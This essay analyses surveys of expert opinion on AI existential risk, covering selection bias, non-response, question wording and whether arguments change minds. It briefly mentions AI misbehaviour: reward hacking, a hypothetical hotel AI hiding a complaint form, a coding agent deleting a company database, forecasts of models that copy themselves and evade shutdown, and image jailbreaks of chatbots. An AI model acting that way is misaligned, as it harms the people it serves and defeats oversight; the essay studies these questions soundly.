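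Probably few people choose a career in AI because of explicit views about risk. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that only 10.3% of AI researchers had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. General enthusiasm for technology could still influence the choice, since it doesn't require much thought about risk.

Career incentives and departures also push down AI researchers' estimates of how hard alignment is. A career building AI gives someone an income, a reputation and friends in the field, which make it uncomfortable to conclude that the work is dangerous. Researchers who do reach that conclusion may leave or move into safety research, so those who remain will be less worried on average.

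The survey offers a hint of this. Among researchers with at least twenty years in their current field, 48.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, a lower share than among respondents as a whole. Among respondents who had started a doctorate by 2003, at least twenty years before the survey, the figure was 54.7%. If age and experience explained the lower figure, the two groups should have similar figures. The gap suggests that staying in one field matters too, but Grace and colleagues don't report the size of either group, so the gap could also be due to chance.

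### Choosing a topic or an employer

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to work on preventing it, and someone who thinks the idea is silly has none. We should therefore expect safety researchers to give high estimates of that risk even if nothing they learn on the job changes their minds.

The clearest case is a survey of attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

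The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a similar outcome a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. The comparison is rough, because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and came more than two years later. But selection alone could produce a gap this large. Nearly half of the AI researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, so a meeting that drew mainly on the most worried of them would have a median far above 5%. The summit's organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserve special attention.

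Selection within the safety community can also lower the estimate. A critic of the survey said the meeting might have underrepresented several groups, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. More campaigners would probably have raised the median, though more academics would probably have lowered it.

The high estimates also don't show that these leaders think alignment is especially hard. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, while people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. Some respondents may have thought that alignment is hard but already gets a fair share of the funding. Still, part of their 25% estimate seems to cover AI systems that do exactly what a dictator wants. The essays that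 attendees shared at the meeting also gave conflicting views of how well alignment work is going.

It is harder to tell how the choice of employer affects expert opinion. Staff of AI companies have a financial incentive to think their products are safe, yet in 2023 the median estimate of extinction risk was the same in industry as in universities. Worried people who join companies to make AI safer may offset this incentive. One respondent to the summit survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the leading AI companies, and was fine with that but wanted the field to do more.

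### Did concern come first, or the arguments?

Safety researchers can reply that they joined the field because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. Similarly, an engineer who joins a campaign to close a bridge after finding cracks in it is worried because of the cracks. Campaigners surveyed about the bridge would express a lot of concern, but it would be foolish to ignore them, because some of them know the bridge well.

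A survey of people campaigning about a bridge's safety would leave out the engineers who inspected it, thought it was sound and went home. To learn about the bridge, we'd want to know what share of all the inspectors were worried. For AI, that means finding people who studied the arguments closely for some reason other than concern.

In a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Ezra Karger says in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood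 each other's arguments by the end, but that their estimates hardly converged.

People can study the arguments at length and remain unconvinced that disaster is likely this century. This weakens the safety researchers' reply but doesn't refute it, because the institute chose the sceptics for their scepticism, and people with firm views may be unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics also accepted more of the case than their 0.12% estimate suggests. They gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population. The concerned group gave 40%.

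The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so their accuracy on those questions doesn't help decide which group to believe.

### How the 2022 tournament found its experts

The tournament's organisers contacted groups that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and company research labs. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and posted a call for participants on the effective altruism movement's online forum. The call asked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000 and included an endorsement from the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

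Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts rated their expertise from their publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. This process left out any experts who didn't apply, perhaps because they think talk of human extinction is overblown.

This recruitment helps to explain why 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Going to a meetup is a weak tie to the movement, and some experts may have gone because they already worked on these risks. But the experts who share the movement's concern about AI probably raised the group's estimates.

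It was also more unusual for an expert to join the tournament than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts as a hobby. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who took part were therefore unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. The organisers could test this by giving both groups a personality questionnaire. About half of the experts later dropped out, so those who stayed may have been even more unusual.

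Superforecasters are also a selected group, since they earned the title by predicting events over short periods, when dramatic change is rare. On the tournament's short-run questions, simple rules such as extending the current trend did well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If earlier competitions were similar, they would have rewarded people who tend to expect little change, and such people will probably give low estimates of an unprecedented disaster.

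### Who replied to Müller and Bostrom

Response rates differed widely between the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The last column of the table shows how far the average probability of existential catastrophe would have moved if the people who didn't answer the survey had all said 0% or all said 100%.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Possible average for everyone invited |
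|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 16% to 51% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 9% to 60% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2% to 73% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 1% to 90% |

The ranges overlap, so non-response could account for all the differences between groups. It is a less plausible explanation for the high estimate from the AGI conferences. Even if every attendee who didn't reply had answered 0%, that group would average 16%, twice the 8% from the most-cited authors who replied. For the most-cited authors as a group to match the AGI attendees who replied, the 71 authors who didn't reply would have needed to average about 31%. Much of the selection in the AGI group probably happened before the survey, when people decided to attend a conference on general AI.

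Some of the differences in response rates come from how the survey was distributed, not from people's opinions. Müller and Bostrom announced the survey at the Oxford meeting and sent it out about ten days later, but people from the philosophy conference got it more than a year after the event. They had no individual addresses for members of the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list, and messages to a list are easy to ignore.

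The invitation to the most-cited authors said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have attracted people who worry about those dangers and put off those who don't. To counter this, the invitation urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise was "futile or misguided".

Müller and Bostrom also picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did, and on the whole they did not expect advanced AI to arrive later than other respondents did. But three answers are too few to show what the majority who didn't respond thought, and the comparison covered only dates, not risk.

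### What a 15% response rate allows

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 AI researchers, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Of those who answered one version of the survey's question about extinction, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 7% (0.15 × 47%), if none of the people who stayed silent held it, to 92% (7% + 85%), if they all did. Without some assumption about the silent 85%, the survey can't narrow this range, even with more answers at the same response rate. The usual margin of error for this question, about three percentage points, accounts only for chance in who got the question, not for who chose to reply.

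Neither extreme is believable. For the true share to be 25%, about 28% of concerned researchers and 11% of the others would have had to reply. That gap is large for a survey whose invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though it's close to the gap in this section's opening example.

Grace and colleagues took several steps to avoid such a difference. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Payment raised the response rate substantially, so they then offered it to everyone. Money gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. Of the people who started answering, 95% finished the survey, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

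They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. They report that most groups responded at similar rates, but some of the differences were sizeable.

| Group | Participation | Views on risk among those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
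| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person | Nearly the same as everyone else |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person | Higher median for extinction among those with a first degree from Asia |

These gaps probably had little effect on the results. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, and a fuller response from Asia would have raised the estimate. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these traits hardly predict what someone thinks about AI, so a sample can have the right mix of professors and engineers and still include too many who are worried about AI.

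A better check is how much respondents had thought about the subject. Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Most of them would say they had given the social impacts of advanced AI a great deal of thought, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. Even if everyone in that 10.3% gave extinction at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 47% to 41%. People who had barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken part out of concern, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

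Some people stay away because they dislike this kind of research. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Of the 12 who used it, two wanted to avoid helping causes they opposed. These causes were slowing AI down and drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present-day problems. Suppose a tenth of all non-respondents felt this way, none of that tenth thought extinction at least 10% likely, and the other non-respondents had the same views as the people who replied. Then 43% of everyone invited would think extinction at least 10% likely.

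Both adjustments are small, but they rely on guesses about people who never answered. The problem is worse in University College London's 2024 survey, which reached more researchers but had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50, which should bring in researchers who would otherwise ignore the invitation. If their estimates matched those of people who replied for $50, the worst cases would be much harder to believe.

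## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The wording of a survey's questions could create or hide a gap between two fields, even if everyone in both fields answered. AI Impacts has asked randomly chosen AI researchers different versions of the same question, and some of the resulting differences in their answers are much larger than those between subfields of AI.

Wording distorts a comparison between fields if the fields get different questions, or if they understand the same question differently. A phrase that adds three percentage points to everyone's answer doesn't change the gap between economists and computer scientists. There is good evidence on how much asking different questions matters, but the main surveys of AI experts have not tested whether fields understand the same question differently.

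### Three questions about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each researcher one of three questions about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace and colleagues report how many researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

| Cause of the extinction or loss of power | Answers | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
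| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

A deadline rules out later disasters, so it makes sense that fewer people gave a high answer when there was one.

The result for loss of control makes less sense. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to wipe out humanity, AI advances would have caused the extinction but loss of control would not. Extinction from AI advances in general must therefore be at least as likely as extinction from loss of control, yet more people gave loss of control a 10% chance. A four-point difference would arise by luck about one time in eleven, so the true shares may be equal. But even equal shares would suggest that respondents gave almost no weight to the other ways AI could cause extinction.

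The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1980s that people often rate a specific story as more likely than a general event that includes it. Naming loss of control may have had the same effect here by making extinction easier to imagine.

The median answer doubled, from 5% to 10%, when the question asked about loss of control instead of AI advances in general. If one team had asked philosophers about loss of control and another had asked computer scientists about AI advances in general, the philosophers would have seemed twice as worried even if the two fields agreed.

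All the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and only 38% gave at least 10% to the "extremely bad" one. These answers were lower than those to the questions about extinction alone, even though the category is broader than extinction and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. The format may explain the difference, because every point given to "extremely bad" had to come from another outcome, while a question about extinction alone lists no other outcomes. Müller and Bostrom also used a five-outcome format, which is another reason not to compare their philosophers and engineers with the experts in the 2022 tournament.

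Some changes in wording do not affect the answers. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about bias in AI systems, before asking how much society should prioritise such research. The example made no difference to their answers.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than people. It described the work as tasks in one version of the question and as occupations in another. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. These dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

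Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the two versions differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to make forecasts for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

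A survey of economists might well ask about occupations, while a survey of computer scientists might ask about tasks. The two fields could then appear to disagree by almost seventy years even if they had the same expectations. In surveys from 2016 and 2017, the forecasts of machine learning researchers and roboticists differed by only eight years.

Forecast dates also depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. Someone who sees a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years should give the same forecast either way, but the 50% point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied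 probabilities.

Grace and colleagues found that the question format affected every forecast in the 2016 survey. They found no clear guidance on whether asking for years or for probabilities is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the answers from all four of their groups would probably have implied later dates if the question had asked for probabilities instead.

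### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, from 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails to 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

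The public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 2% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 0.38%. The public's estimate is therefore about five times the superforecasters' if we use the percentages, and more than 100,000 times lower than theirs if we use the odds.

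The institute changed the format and the examples at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples may have lowered the odds people gave, since several were very unlikely events. The percentages may also have been too high, because people seldom use percentages for anything rarer than 1 in 100. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples, and others odds with everyday examples such as rolling a five on a die.

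Nobody knows how much the format affects experts. In a comment on the tournament's results, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the format probably affected participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' estimates only tenfold and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the eightfold gap between them would disappear.

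However, Grace and colleagues note that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates, even though they had the most practice with small probabilities. Those researchers may have been more worried for other reasons.

### What people mention unprompted

In its 2024 survey, University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

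The 3.4% leaves out some related worries. The team counted "alignment and control" as a separate topic, with 4.0% of answers, and had others for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these topics cover at most 12% of the answers, and possibly less, because some answers counted towards more than one topic.

In AI Impacts' survey, 47% of AI researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance, while in University College London's, 3.4% named it when asked what worried them most. These results are compatible because the questions differed. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is certain that AI is already spreading false news could reasonably name false news as his biggest worry. He would then be among the 47% but not the 3.4%.

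Misinformation shows the same pattern. Only 8.8% of researchers brought it up in answer to the open question, but when AI Impacts put it on a list of eleven scenarios in 2023, 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The low figure on the open question doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about misinformation. Each scenario on the list, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, got substantial or extreme concern from more than 30%.

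Karanam is right that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most. What researchers worry about most suggests which problems they would talk about or work on first, but not how likely they think extinction is or how hard they think alignment is.

Open-ended questions would also make it harder to compare fields, because the results depend on people's vocabulary. A philosopher might call a fear "existential risk" and a security researcher might call the same fear "loss of control of autonomous systems", and the person sorting the answers could put them under different topics. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment.

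### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity of the outcome in a question also affects how many people say they are worried. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, 47% of AI researchers were seriously concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. The researchers were judging a much worse outcome, so the gap doesn't show that the public worries more about jobs than they do. Grace and colleagues suggest that this difference in severity partly explains the gap, though the explanation doesn't fit every poll. In one poll, 68% of voters were concerned about "mass unemployment", while in another, 50% were concerned about the milder "replacement of jobs".

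The low threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for catastrophe has a similar effect. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. The method is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition, while leaving the real ones. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

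For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures.

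One of the 24 risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, which fell to 9% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in the 2022 tournament, where the threshold was 800 million deaths, gave much lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

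The definition could also produce differences between fields within the Delphi study, because it covered ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, environmental damage and violations of human rights. An economist might think first of a $100 billion financial crash, and a political philosopher of permanent authoritarian rule. If the economist gave a higher probability, this might only mean that such a crash is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. Worldwide authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

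MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* doesn't report results by discipline or profession, although its varied panel included risk managers from financial services, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers. The data are public, so someone may be able to compare these groups.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so different people rated different risks. When the whole panel chose their top three worries from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by severity. The experts who rated its severity may have disagreed with the rest of the panel about this risk, or the panel may have taken "most concerned" to mean something different from "most severe".

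### What alignment means in different fields

People in different fields can also mean different things by the same word. Suppose a researcher asks people from four fields how hard it will be to align a hotel chain's AI system that hid the complaint form to reduce complaints.

A machine learning researcher would probably see a fault in the system's objective or its training. The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts mentions two common faults. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where it learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards.

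Economists study a problem similar to AI alignment, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's objective to a contract that can't cover every situation. Human contracts still work fairly well, partly because laws and social norms fill the gaps. An economist might therefore think alignment is manageable, because companies deal with imperfect contracts every day, or very hard, because social norms and the threat of losing a job may not influence an AI system.

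A philosopher may ask whose wishes an AI system should follow when people want different things, such as managers who want fewer complaints and guests who want to be heard. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment has a technical part and a normative part, and that the main challenge in the normative part is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept. Someone who counts this challenge as part of alignment could call alignment extremely hard even if engineers could make AI systems follow any instruction perfectly.

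A security researcher may ask what happens when a guest tries to trick the system into giving refunds. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse them under attack. They found that specially designed images could get chatbots that accept images to produce harmful text. By this standard, a system isn't aligned if one determined attacker can make it misbehave, even if it behaves well for a million ordinary guests.

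If a philosopher and a security researcher answered "very hard" and a machine learning researcher answered "fairly hard", they might not disagree about anything, because each could have a different problem in mind. They could also all answer "hard" while talking about different problems. Each of these problems is a typical concern of one field, but many people know more than one meaning of the question.

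Comments in the Delphi study show that experts read the same definition differently. One expert pointed out that a model can be aligned to its user but not to society, and counted a coding system that deletes a company's database as an AI pursuing its own goal. Another did not think today's tools were advanced enough to create their own goals. The two could expect the same accidents and still give this risk very different probabilities. The comments are anonymous, so they don't show whether experts in the same field tended to read the definition the same way.

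When the experts rated "AI welfare and rights", some had harm to AI systems in mind and others harm to people. This made the ratings unreliable, so Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

### Testing whether fields use a scale alike

A question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same view give the same answers, apart from chance, whatever group they belong to. For a comparison between fields, this means:

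P(answer | view, field) = P(answer | view)

A question works the same way across fields if, once you know what someone thinks, knowing their field doesn't help you predict their answer. Otherwise, a gap between two fields could come from how people in them interpret and answer the question rather than from what they believe.

Researchers can't observe people's views directly, but they can ask everyone to rate the same short scenarios and compare the ratings. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). People in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Respondents also rated imaginary people with varying degrees of political influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's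 self-rating with these ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

A survey about alignment could do the same with problems that engineers have already solved. The table shows invented median ratings from two fields, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Problem | Economists | Security researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people solved it in a month | 1 | 2 |
| A hundred people solved it in two years | 3 | 4 |
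| A thousand people solved it in ten years | 4 | 5 |
| **Aligning highly capable AI** | **4** | **4** |

The plain question alone would have hidden a large disagreement between the economists and the security researchers, because both fields give alignment a 4. The shared scenarios show that the economists rate it like the problem that took a thousand people ten years, while the security researchers rate it like the one that took a hundred people two years.

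If the scenarios described unsolved alignment problems, such as an AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test, security researchers might give higher ratings because they think such problems are harder. Using those ratings to adjust the answers would then remove a real disagreement along with the difference in how people use the scale. Stating how much work each problem took avoids this, as long as both fields interpret the scenarios the same way.

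For questions about probability, researchers could randomly vary the wording within each field and check whether it affects one field more than another. They could ask half of each field's respondents about loss of control and the other half about AI advances in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the wording shifts the share of concerned people by ten percentage points more in one field than in the other, a survey would need about 780 people per version in each field, or more than 3,100 in total. With 60 people in each field, roughly the number of economists who answer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the difference would have to be about 50 points to be detected as reliably.

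It is much easier to ask a few people from each field to think aloud while they fill in a draft questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts from research, policy and industry. The testers pointed out that the $10 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe was too low, and the team raised it to $100 billion before the study began.

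## Whether training itself shifts the judgment

If every economist and computer scientist answered the same question about AI risk and the two groups still gave different estimates, their training might be the reason. During a degree, people could learn particular arguments about AI, past cases to compare it with, or a standard for how much proof to require before believing a claim. People who disagree about AI risk do differ in these ways, but none of the studies below shows that their degrees caused the differences. Older debates about nuclear waste and climate change give clearer evidence that fields can disagree about a risk, though not that training is the cause.

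### Knowing the arguments

An AI researcher can have a successful career without learning the main arguments that alignment is hard. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as the survival and resources mentioned in Russell's passage.

Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew this idea and three others from AI safety research.

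| Concept | Knew it well or a fair amount | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

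According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least a fair amount. Gaps in knowledge were also common within machine learning, where about 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a long-established statistical tool.

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These patterns are only tendencies. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such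 risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The people who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationship was fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

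Even this correlation could come from a handful of people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and on average they rated the statement about overstated risks 1.7 points lower than everyone else did, or 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose that familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within either group. The correlation across the whole sample would then be:

r = share of safety researchers × share of others × gap in familiarity × gap in opinion

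Both gaps are in standard deviations. If safety researchers were 1.9 standard deviations more familiar with the term, the result would be 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.9 × (−1.45) ≈ −0.23, the same as the correlation Field found. A gap that large is plausible, since it would mean that most safety researchers knew the term well and most others had barely heard of it. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this group explains it.

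In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, too, researchers who had thought more about the subject were more concerned, but only on some questions. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 9%, against 5% for the others. On the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and those who had thought more gave a higher median to an extremely good one (15% against 10%).

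Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference on the long-run question. Of those who had thought more, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But the 71% conflicts with the median of 5% for the same group, which means that at least half of them answered 5% or less. The gap between 9% and 5% is therefore safer to use.

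### Does reading the arguments change people's minds?

Concern might lead people to the arguments instead of the other way round.

Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the alignment problem
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
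- a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline

Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

The experiment was too small to show whether training itself shifts the judgment. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in final ratings between Russell's excerpt and the *WIRED* article only if the difference was at least about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading is more sensitive, but few five-minute readings would move an expert by even half a point.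 A short text is also a poor substitute for a degree, which involves years of reading and discussion.

People who start with less knowledge may change their judgment more, as many did at the Harvard event about AI risk, but the study of that event had no comparison group.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 follow-up to the forecasting tournament that gave participants far more time to consider the arguments. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group.

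For eight weeks, participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Debate may therefore have moved the estimates even less than the medians suggest.

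Both sides understood each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
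| Evaluators conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The fourth row shows that they weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

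The two groups' forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a severe fall in human wellbeing, were much closer (30% and 40%). But the groups expected these outcomes at different times.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
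| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.

The longer period accounts for only part of the agreement. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the wider set of outcomes by the same date was less than five times theirs. Including less extreme disasters therefore removes most of the relative gap, even without extending the period. The wider set also includes deliberate misuse of AI, so these forecasts don't show that the groups agree about how hard alignment is.

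### What people compare AI with

The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed to new technologies that took a long time to spread and to earlier fears that came to little, such as the Y2K bug. The concerned group compared advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals there died out.

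A choice like this can keep two people in disagreement even if they respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose Ines compares AI to 100 earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of cases, which gives her a starting estimate of 1/102, or about 1%. Jonas compares AI to the arrival of humans and finds, in this invented example, that a third of the comparable species died out, so he starts at 33%.

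Both then see an experiment whose result is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. They should each multiply their odds by three:

- Ines goes from odds of 1 to 101 to odds of 3 to 101, or about 3%.
- Jonas goes from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 3 to 2, or 60%.

The two are now further apart in percentage points, although neither has ignored the evidence. To agree, they would have to discuss which comparison is better, and the experiment provides little evidence about that.

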